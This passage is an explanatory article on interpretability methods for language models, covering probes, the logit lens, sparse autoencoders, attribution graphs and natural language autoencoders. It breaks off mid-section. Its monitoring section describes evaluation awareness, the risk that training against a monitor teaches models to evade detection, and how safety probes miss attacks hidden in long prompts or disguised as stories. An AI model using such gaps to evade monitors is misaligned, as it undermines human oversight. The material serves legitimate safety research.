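# Limits of interpretability methods for neural networks: what can be observed without disturbing the system

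## What can be read from a neural network, and what counts as disturbing it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers fill the program with random numbers and then adjust them over a very large set of examples until the outputs are right, rather than writing its rules by hand. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on networks with billions of these adjustable numbers, and nobody, including the people who trained them, can generally explain how they arrive at a given answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out by examining the inside of the network.

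Researchers can read any number in a neural network without altering the computation, an advantage most sciences lack. But billions of raw numbers explain little, and methods that give better explanations often change the network in some way. So it matters how much we can learn from the numbers alone, and how the changes affect the network.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table. Each list is typically several thousand numbers long. "The capital of France is" becomes about five lists. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

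Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For the last token, "is", it computes a score for every token up to that point, then averages numbers derived from those tokens, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. Information about "France" can thus reach the position where the model predicts the next word. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Thousands of units called neurons each compute a weighted sum of the list and pass it through a simple function that pushes negative values to zero or near it. The MLP then converts the results back into a list of the original length.

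Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its result to it:

list after the layer = list before + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the network converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, perhaps "Paris", appends it to the text and starts again for the next token.

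A neural network's weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations, such as the contents of the residual stream or the values of the neurons, are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Passive reading means recording or analysing weights or activations without changing what the network computes.

Researchers usually want to find features and circuits, rather than read individual activations for their own sake. Features are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, such as a text being in French or a bracket still being open. Circuits are the subsets of components and connections that carry out a particular behaviour. Neither is labelled in the network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features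 to subatomic particles, unseen entities that scientists have to posit to explain what they can observe.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a feature often can't be read from a single neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A toy example shows that this can work. Suppose a list of only two numbers stores three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, the list is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features show up at half strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel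 and every reading is zero. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as few features are active at once, but no single number in the list belongs to any one feature.

### Recording, repeating and copying

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that observations in interpretability are "exactly precise", that experiments are "perfectly reproducible", and that a researcher can intervene at any point of the computation. They compare this researcher to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Chris Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* compares the study of artificial networks with the study of brains. A neuroscientist can record only some of the neurons in a brain, has limited choice over which, and can present only a limited number of stimuli. In an artificial network, it is not unusual to record every neuron's response to millions of stimuli.

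Recording an activation doesn't change it, because the activation already exists as a digital number in a computer's memory and recording only copies the bits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes the activations at layer l as a function of the activations at layer l − 1, with the weights fixed, and this function has no term for an observer.

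In practice, storage and time limit how much of a network's activity can be recorded. A model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each, produces about a quarter of a megabyte per token for the residual stream alone, or some 262 gigabytes for a million tokens. Researchers therefore keep a sample, or a few layers, and rerun the input if they later want the rest. Copying values off the processor also delays the answer, though it doesn't change it. The delay matters to a company that monitors a live service.

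Repetition is the less certain half of the claim, because computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that different generations of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run these models) add the same numbers in different orders. The order can also change on a single chip, because a busy service processes requests in batches and the batch size affects how the chip splits up the work. The programmer Simon Willison relays the conclusion of the company Thinking Machines Lab that hosted models give different answers to identical requests mainly because the load varies, which changes the batch size.

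The discrepancies are tiny at first. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications on three types of GPU, using an earlier method that already calculates at higher precision than usual. None of the seven gave identical bits on all three. Where two chips disagreed, 88 to 99% of the output numbers differed, but by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. These differences matter when two candidate tokens are almost tied, because rounding can then change which one is chosen. From that token onwards, the two runs are processing different texts.

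How much the running conditions matter depends on what one measures. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports how much accuracy varies when only those conditions change. For one reasoning model with eight billion weights, running on four GPUs, the standard deviation on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest was 8.39%. The contest has only 30 questions, so this amounts to two or three answers. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, no model in the same comparison had a standard deviation above 1.6%.

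Engineers can remove most of this variation by fixing the order of the additions. Cooper and colleagues did so for the large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation, and got identical bits on all three chips. Other operations, including attention, still ran on ordinary code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for repeatable runs in LMSYS's serving software, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines Lab had reported.

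The record of a given run is exact. A second run matches it exactly only if the researcher fixes the hardware, the batch and the order of operations, as well as the random seed if the program picks tokens at random. Even passive reading can slightly change the results, because software that exposes an intermediate value may be unable to merge two steps it would otherwise merge, which can change the rounding. A careful researcher checks for this by comparing the outputs with logging on and off.

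### Moore's machines

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore showed that you cannot always observe a deterministic machine without disturbing it, even when no quantum physics is involved. He considered machines with a few internal states. The experimenter knows all of the machine's rules, types inputs, sees outputs, and tries to work out which state the machine started in.

Svozil's *Undecidability everywhere?* gives a simple example of a machine with three states and three keys, each numbered 1 to 3. When a key is pressed, the display shows 1 if the key matches the current state and 0 otherwise. Either way, the machine then moves to the state with the same number as the key.

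Suppose the experimenter presses key 1. If the display shows 1, the machine started in state 1 and the problem is solved. If it shows 0, the machine started in state 2 or 3, but it is now in state 1 either way. No later key press can show which it was, because the first one erased the difference. If all three starting states were equally likely, the best strategy succeeds two times in three, because the first key press identifies the starting state a third of the time and otherwise the experimenter has to guess between two.

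In *Automata*, Calude and Calude (2002) restate a theorem that Moore proved with a four-state example. For any two of the states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no single experiment can identify the starting state. An experiment that begins with input 1 cannot separate states 1 and 2, and one that begins with input 0 cannot separate states 1 and 3. Calude and Calude describe this as a discrete analogue of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which measuring a particle's position interferes with measuring its velocity.

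The analogy holds only while the rules of the game do. Give the experimenter a second copy of Svozil's machine, in the same unknown state, and press key 1 on one and key 2 on the other:

| Starting state | Display after key 1 on the original | Display after key 2 on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Every starting state now gives a different pair of outputs. As Svozil notes in *Computational universes*, Moore had already distinguished the case of a single machine from that of many identical copies, and the limit disappears with copies. Physicists cannot avoid the limit this way for an electron, because its unknown quantum state cannot be copied. The other way to avoid it is to open the box and look at the state directly, which Svozil's rules also forbid.

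A researcher who holds a network's weights can easily copy the network, together with the text it has processed so far, and read its internal state. Networks do erase information as they run (a function that sets negative values to zero maps all of them to the same number), but a log of the earlier values preserves that information.

A person who can only chat with a model is closer to Moore's experimenter. Each question becomes part of the text the network processes, so it can change the answers to later questions. A new conversation works as a fresh copy if the service carries no hidden memory between chats.

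### Three kinds of claim

Reading a network's state at will shows which values occurred, but that alone doesn't show which of them mattered. Joshi and colleagues classify interpretability researchers' claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates what goes with what (association), what changes if we act (intervention) and what would have happened otherwise (counterfactual).

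A very small network shows the difference. It has input x, two internal activations a = x and b = x, and output y = 2a + 0b. In any log of natural runs, a and b are equal and each predicts y perfectly, so association gives no reason to prefer a over b. Intervention does, because setting b to zero does not change the output, while setting a to zero makes the output zero on every input. A counterfactual concerns a particular run that happened, such as one with input 3 and output 6. Had a been 1 on that run, the output would have been 2.

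More logging could not have distinguished a from b. This is an instance of a general result by Bareinboim and colleagues. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises it, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions.

Joshi and colleagues use the realistic example of a model that refuses some requests and complies with others. If the activations at one layer predict refusal, that is evidence that a researcher can decode refusal from that layer, but not that the layer produces it, because something earlier in the network might cause both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting those activations changes the refusal rate, that is evidence that they affect refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that they are the only mechanism, or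 that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The counterfactual question is which change inside the network would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered with harmful help.

Passive reading of activations therefore supports claims of association. Weights can also show what a change would do. In the toy network, anyone can see the zero in front of b by reading the formula, without an experiment. The weights of a large network likewise determine the effect of changing any activation, but that effect passes through dozens of layers. The practical way to calculate it is to run the network with the changed value, which is an intervention even in a copy used for nothing else.

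Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That looks too pessimistic for individual activations, because a researcher can run the same prompt through the same network again with one activation changed. In their own refusal example, they accept that one can establish what a given change would have done on a given run. Their concern has more force for claims about concepts. To say what would have happened "if the model had not taken the request for a joke", a researcher must first decide which change to the activations counts as removing that idea and nothing else.

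### How study can alter the network

Joshi and colleagues use two iron filings to illustrate why researchers do more than observe. One filing is magnetised, but the two look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Some interpretability methods similarly reveal differences by acting on the network, and they disturb it in different ways.

The most direct way to disturb a network is to intervene on it, which means changing an internal activation during a run to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. These interventions leave the weights unchanged, so the next run can proceed unaffected. But they can lead to wrong conclusions about how the network normally works, because the altered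 state may lie outside the natural distribution (the range of states the network reaches on real inputs without intervention) and may activate a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on all natural inputs.

Other researchers replace activations with a reconstruction. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Applying it to logged activations doesn't disturb the original network, however accurate its reconstructions are. But if researchers put the rewritten activations back into the computation, the network runs on an approximation that lacks whatever the dictionary missed.

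Researchers can also train a network from scratch, or retrain an existing one, so that its internals are easier to read. This changes the weights, so the result is a different network from the one people use. It may still be worth studying, but findings about it carry over only if the two networks work alike.

The remaining disturbance comes from the model's reaction to being observed. Logging alone doesn't cause this reaction, because copying bits doesn't change the text that the network processes. Test prompts, however, can differ from ordinary requests in ways that a capable model can detect. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's internal representation, stated or not, that it is being tested. An exact record of such a run can still show how the model behaves in tests rather than in ordinary use.

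## Reading activations without changing them

Researchers have two standard passive methods for identifying what information recorded activations contain. They can train a small classifier on the activations or run them through the network's own output step.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier with one weight for each number in the activation list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the method's most productive years to 2016–2019, when researchers used it to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as a word's grammatical category or the length of a sentence.

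Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the 20th layer of a model registers that a text is in French. The researcher runs several thousand texts through the model, some French and some not, and saves the residual stream after layer 20 at the last token of each. This gives a list h of, say, 4,096 numbers per text, with a label of 1 for French and 0 for anything else. The researcher then fits 4,096 weights w and an offset b in the formula

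p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The dot product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight in w and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b, but not the model's own weights, until p is close to 1 for the French texts and close to 0 for the others.

The last step is to test the probe on texts that weren't used to fit it, because a probe with 4,096 weights and an offset can fit almost any set of 4,097 texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. The test texts should also differ from the first set in other ways. If the French texts in both sets were all news and the English ones were all computer code, a probe that detects news would pass.

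A poor score is also ambiguous, because a linear probe can fail even when the activations fully determine the property. Suppose two activations are each 0 or 1, and the property holds when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would need b < 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0. Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must then be positive, which contradicts the last condition, so no linear probe works. A probe with a hidden layer handles this case easily. But the more a probe can compute, the less we can learn about the network from its success, because the probe may be working out the answer itself.

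### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. A probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on could score well just by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without using anything the network has computed about the sentence. To test for this, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and trains a second probe on these labels. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy on the real labels minus the second probe's accuracy on the random ones.

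Hewitt and Liang tested linear probes for grammatical category on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Selectivity was 26.0 points on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Raw accuracy was higher on the first layer, and the second layer did no better on that measure than a baseline with random representations. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely on word identity, which is harder to read from the second layer, so probes there have to rely more on what the network has computed.

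The check can mislead because it assumes that the network's activations cannot help a probe predict random labels. Each label depends only on the word, and activations usually encode the word, so a high score on random labels may come partly from the activations and not from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts, and it scored 74.48% on the random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite.

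### The logit lens

Unlike probes, the logit lens doesn't require labels, because it uses the network's own output step. At the end of a normal run, the network takes the dot product of the final list with one stored list for each token in its vocabulary. It then converts the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to the list after an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers.

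Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Paris" stored as (1, 0) and "Rome" stored as (0, 1). If the list after layer 10 is (0.2, 0.5), the lens outputs "Rome". If the later layers then add (1.8, 0.1), the final list is (2.0, 0.6) and the network outputs "Paris". Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the final scores are the lens scores plus what the later layers add, ignoring a rescaling step just before the output.

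The lens can only return items from the vocabulary, and it assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one. The Jacobian lens drops the second assumption. It estimates how small changes at a middle layer affect later values, averages the estimate over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to translate the middle layer's activations into the last layer's format. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe an improved version that groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Natural language autoencoders go further and describe an activation in sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations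 of LLM Activations*).

### Decodable but unused

None of these readings shows that the network uses the information a researcher finds. In the toy network from the previous section, two activations both copy the input x, and the output is twice the first activation. Suppose a probe is trained on the second activation to tell whether x is positive. With a weight of 10 and an offset of 0, the probe gives p = 0.99995 for an input of 1 and p = 0.00005 for an input of −1. It is right on every non-zero input, including inputs it was not trained on. But removing the second activation does not change the network's output, as the previous section showed.

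Large networks can contain a lot of information they no longer use, because what an early layer adds to the residual stream can stay readable long after it is last used.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) trained probes on real models to detect hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model makes up. It then pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found, to see whether the model would give the true answer instead. In seven models, the push corrected 0% of the errors, so moving along that direction clearly did not turn false answers into true ones. This doesn't quite prove that the models ignore the information the probe detected, because a model that never learned a fact has no correct answer for the push to bring out.

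### Readable thoughts in latent reasoning models

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) examined the same gap in models that reason without writing anything down. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A latent reasoning model instead feeds its last activation back in as the next input, and repeats this a few times (six in this study) before answering. Researchers call these activations latent thoughts. Earlier studies had decoded them and found what looked like reasoning. In the model Coconut, they seemed to carry out a breadth-first search, which explores all branches of a problem one step at a time. In CODI, they seemed to serve as a scratchpad for arithmetic.

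Aswal and colleagues trained both models from GPT-2 small (124 million weights). They also trained others that lacked a feature thought to be essential. The most important is the pause model, which has the same format and training schedule as Coconut but puts fixed learned tokens where the thoughts would go, so it feeds nothing back. Another is a Coconut model that takes 30% of its training steps from the wrong stage of the schedule. They also used plain GPT-2 and a GPT-2 trained to write out its steps, but only for the readings.

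The first task was to follow chains of logical relations through a graph to a target. Coconut's highest-rated candidate was correct in 65.1% of cases after one latent thought and 92.9% after four, roughly as expected if the model were searching the graph. But the same measure rose from 64.9% to 97.3% in the pause model, so the pattern didn't depend on the feedback that was supposed to produce it. Coconut also hardly needed the thoughts to answer, since its accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% when the researchers removed them.

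On the second task, grade-school arithmetic, the researchers applied the output step at each thought position and counted how often it gave a number from the correct written solution.

| Model (GPT-2) | Thoughts that decode to a correct intermediate step | Accuracy | Accuracy with thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause model | 62.1% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disturbed schedule | 42.1% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
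| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| GPT-2 trained to write its steps | 28.2% | 41.9% | – |
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.4% | 1.4% | – |

The pause model has the most readable thoughts and the lowest accuracy of the four models trained with thought positions. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a model about ten times larger, the disturbed version of Coconut had the least readable thoughts (9.0%) and the highest accuracy of the four (51.7%). An untrained Llama, run through thought positions it had never seen, produced correct intermediate steps about as often as CODI (30.7% versus 30.2%).

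Removing the latent thoughts lowers Coconut's arithmetic score by 28 points, so they do matter for arithmetic. But the study undermines the assumption that a calculation readable in the thoughts is the one the model uses. Even the graph result needs some care, because a model may reach the answer another way once its thoughts are removed. Aswal and colleagues therefore also amplified the parts of the thoughts to which the answer was most sensitive. At high strengths, this changed some of Coconut's answers on the graph task, so the thoughts had some influence there, though far less than the readings suggested. All of these models are small and learned a single task each, and larger ones may make more use of their latent thoughts.

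### Monitors

Much of this doesn't matter if the purpose is to raise an alarm rather than to explain. In the toy network, the probe on the unused activation detects positive inputs perfectly, even though it explains nothing about the output. A company that wants to detect requests for help with a weapon needs a signal that accompanies those requests, whether or not the signal affects the model's answer. The main worry about an unused signal is that it may not last. Further training could alter the unused activation without changing the output, and nobody would notice until the alarm failed. Training a model against the monitor's signal also risks teaching the model to avoid detection.

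Activation monitors also work early and take little compute. In *Detection Without Correction*, a probe's signal was available before the model had produced a word, although output confidence predicted hallucination better than the probe did in every model with more than 410 million weights. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, points out that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to catch.

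In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report figures from a working system at Anthropic. They trained a linear probe to detect conversations that give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe uses the formula above, with h as the joined activations from all layers, and gives a score at every token. In training, they average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't trigger a detection. They also give the most weight to errors on the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless without penalty, even if the conversation later becomes harmful. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless words, but only one goes on to give a recipe for a poison. Ordinary training would push the probe towards p = 0.5 on the shared opening, because half of its labels would be "harmful".

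They tested this probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks got through. Because attacks are rare, false alarms can still far outnumber the attacks caught. If one request in 100,000 were an attack, then out of ten million requests the probe would catch about 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

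Anthropic's system therefore uses the probe only as a first filter. When the probe's score is high, a second classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. During a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. That 0.05% includes any real attacks, so the share of traffic wrongly marked was at most 0.05%. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight target questions. The probe adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion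 weights.

Google DeepMind's results are less favorable. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which look much like ordinary questions about security. The figures below are for probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations, except for the last row, where the model itself classifies the prompt.

| Detector | False alarms: ordinary coding requests | False alarms: harmless security questions | False alarms: very long ordinary prompts | Missed: short attacks | Missed: very long attacks | Missed: attacks disguised as stories |
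|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 14.15% |
| Selected attention probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reader | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The plain linear probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because it averages scores over all tokens. If each attack token scores 10 and every other token scores −1, a hundred attack tokens in a prompt of 200 give an average of 4.5, well above zero. The same hundred tokens in a prompt of 900,000 give an average of −0.999. Taking the highest running average instead of the overall one prevents this dilution, but a long harmless prompt then has hundreds of thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm. The probe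 that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest, which keeps both missed attacks and false alarms low on long prompts.

These rates depend on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a company with other priorities would get different rates. They also combined the probe with a language model, sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe's output was least certain. This gave a lower error than either detector alone, though with wide error bars. Google drew on these findings for the probes it has since put into Gemini.

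Still, the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Gemini itself missed 21%. Both laboratories' figures are for 2025 models and a kind of harm that people can label by reading the conversation. No such labels exist for a model's concealed intentions, so researchers have to produce examples themselves, perhaps by instructing a model to lie. A probe trained on these examples may detect the instruction rather than the lie.

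## Translating activations into features and sentences

A probe finds only what a researcher thinks to look for and can label. Other methods need no labels, because they train a second model to translate activations into a form people can read, such as a list of features or a paragraph of English. These methods don't disturb the original network, so any error comes from the translation.

### Sparse autoencoders

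A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation list h in two steps. An encoder computes a strength for every feature in a large dictionary, and a decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training adjusts both sets of weights W and both offsets b to minimise, over many logged activations,

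‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between h and ĥ. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most features at zero. Without it, the autoencoder could copy h perfectly by using two features for each number in h, one for positive values and one for negative, and we would learn nothing new from the features. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* uses this form of the loss, and other versions limit the number of active features differently.

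In the earlier toy example, with three features stored in two numbers, suppose the encoder and decoder both use the three true directions. The encoder reads a single active feature correctly but, as before, reads two active features at half strength each. If the first two are active, h is (0.5, 0.87), but the decoder returns only about (0.25, 0.43). The penalty adds another error. When a single feature has strength 1, the loss for a reading f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best reading is 0.9, even though the dictionary is perfect.

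For each token, an SAE outputs a short list of numbered features and their strengths. A person or a language model then names each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The usual check on a name is whether it predicts where the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this check cannot distinguish what the feature represents from something that merely accompanies it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made this kind of mistake even in arithmetic in *Circuit Tracing*, where they took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

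The lists also get long. An SAE works on one token at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of readings. In the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson describe averaging the residual stream over a whole message before applying the SAE. In one test, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 that contains no 9, and it answered 95 (the right answer is 88). The strongest per-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature from the averaged activations concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. However, averaging loses detail. When a language model used the features to pick out a message from a set of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with per-token ones.

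### Putting the reconstruction back

To find out how much an SAE misses, researchers replace h with ĥ partway through a run and let the later layers continue from there. They then measure the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, applied SAEs to GPT-4 at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. When an SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its training compute. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq considered this the best published result, and guessed that most SAEs kept the equivalent of 1 to 10% of the training compute, or less. The GPT-4 result was for one SAE at one layer, and using several at once could make the predictions worse. These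 compute equivalents are rough because they depend on fitted curves relating compute to loss.

Another common measure makes the same damage look small. Suppose the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE inserted, and 13 with the whole residual stream set to zero. The SAE then "recovers" (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%, of the loss. But an increase in loss from 2 to 3 is equivalent to going from choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 20.

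The fraction of variance explained can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a list has two numbers, the first always 10 or −10 and the second always 1 or −1, and the output depends only on the second. A translation that keeps only the first number explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%, but loses all the information that determines the output.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) uses "dark matter" to mean the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves unexplained. Because of this unexplained part, an SAE's failure to find a feature is only weak evidence that the network isn't using it. The features the SAE does find aren't wrong on that account.

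### Replacement models and attribution graphs

An SAE shows which features are active at a layer, but not how one leads to another. To study those links, researchers use a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input using sparse features. Ameisen and colleagues built a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replaced every MLP with this transcoder and left the attention components unchanged. The resulting network, called a replacement model, approximates the original.

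Their largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but on prompts chosen for that study, so the figures aren't comparable.

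*DifFRACT* (2026) gives a visible example of the information transcoders lose. It replaced all 32 targeted MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with its transcoders. The new images kept the composition, object placement and style of the originals, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly. Where an MLP outputs 7 and the transcoder outputs 5, for example, they add an error term of 2. They also fix the attention scores and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the error terms are specific to that input, so the match holds only for it. Because the corrections guarantee the match, it isn't evidence that the transcoder works the way the original does.

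An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Each arrow's size is the activation of the node it starts from multiplied by a weight. If a "Dallas" feature has activation 2 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 1.5, it contributes 3 to the Texas feature's input. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows a path through a Texas feature to the output "Austin".

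Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so the explanation stops wherever it reaches one. For one graph they present as representative, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80, meaning that features and tokens supply about 80% of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by the nodes' importance. The replacement score, the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt, is 0.61. It is lower because gaps accumulate across steps. If two successive steps are each 80% explained, only 64% of the result can be traced back to the start. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with 70 to 80% of the variance explained.

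On other prompts, a graph can fail completely. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. Graphs also leave out how the model computes where to attend. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to option B, but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

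Even if the substitute model matched the original on every input tested, it might compute its answers differently. For example, x² and x are equal when x is 0 or 1, but not when x is 2. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make the same change in both models and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grow over further layers. Specific claims can be more accurate than this average suggests. For instance, replacing the Texas feature with a California one made the original model answer "Sacramento", as the graph predicted.

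### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary text instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation without seeing the original.

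The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. The researchers rescale the activation and insert it in place of one special token's embedding. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the passages inside another fixed prompt, and a final learned step converts its last activation into the reconstruction.

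Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the same squared error as in an SAE. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is discrete words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. In the version for open models, the verbaliser generates several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely.

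This objective does not require readable English, and in some early experiments the text became gibberish while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on text by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. During the main training, a penalty also keeps the verbaliser's style close to this starting point.

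They report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error if the guess is always the mean activation)

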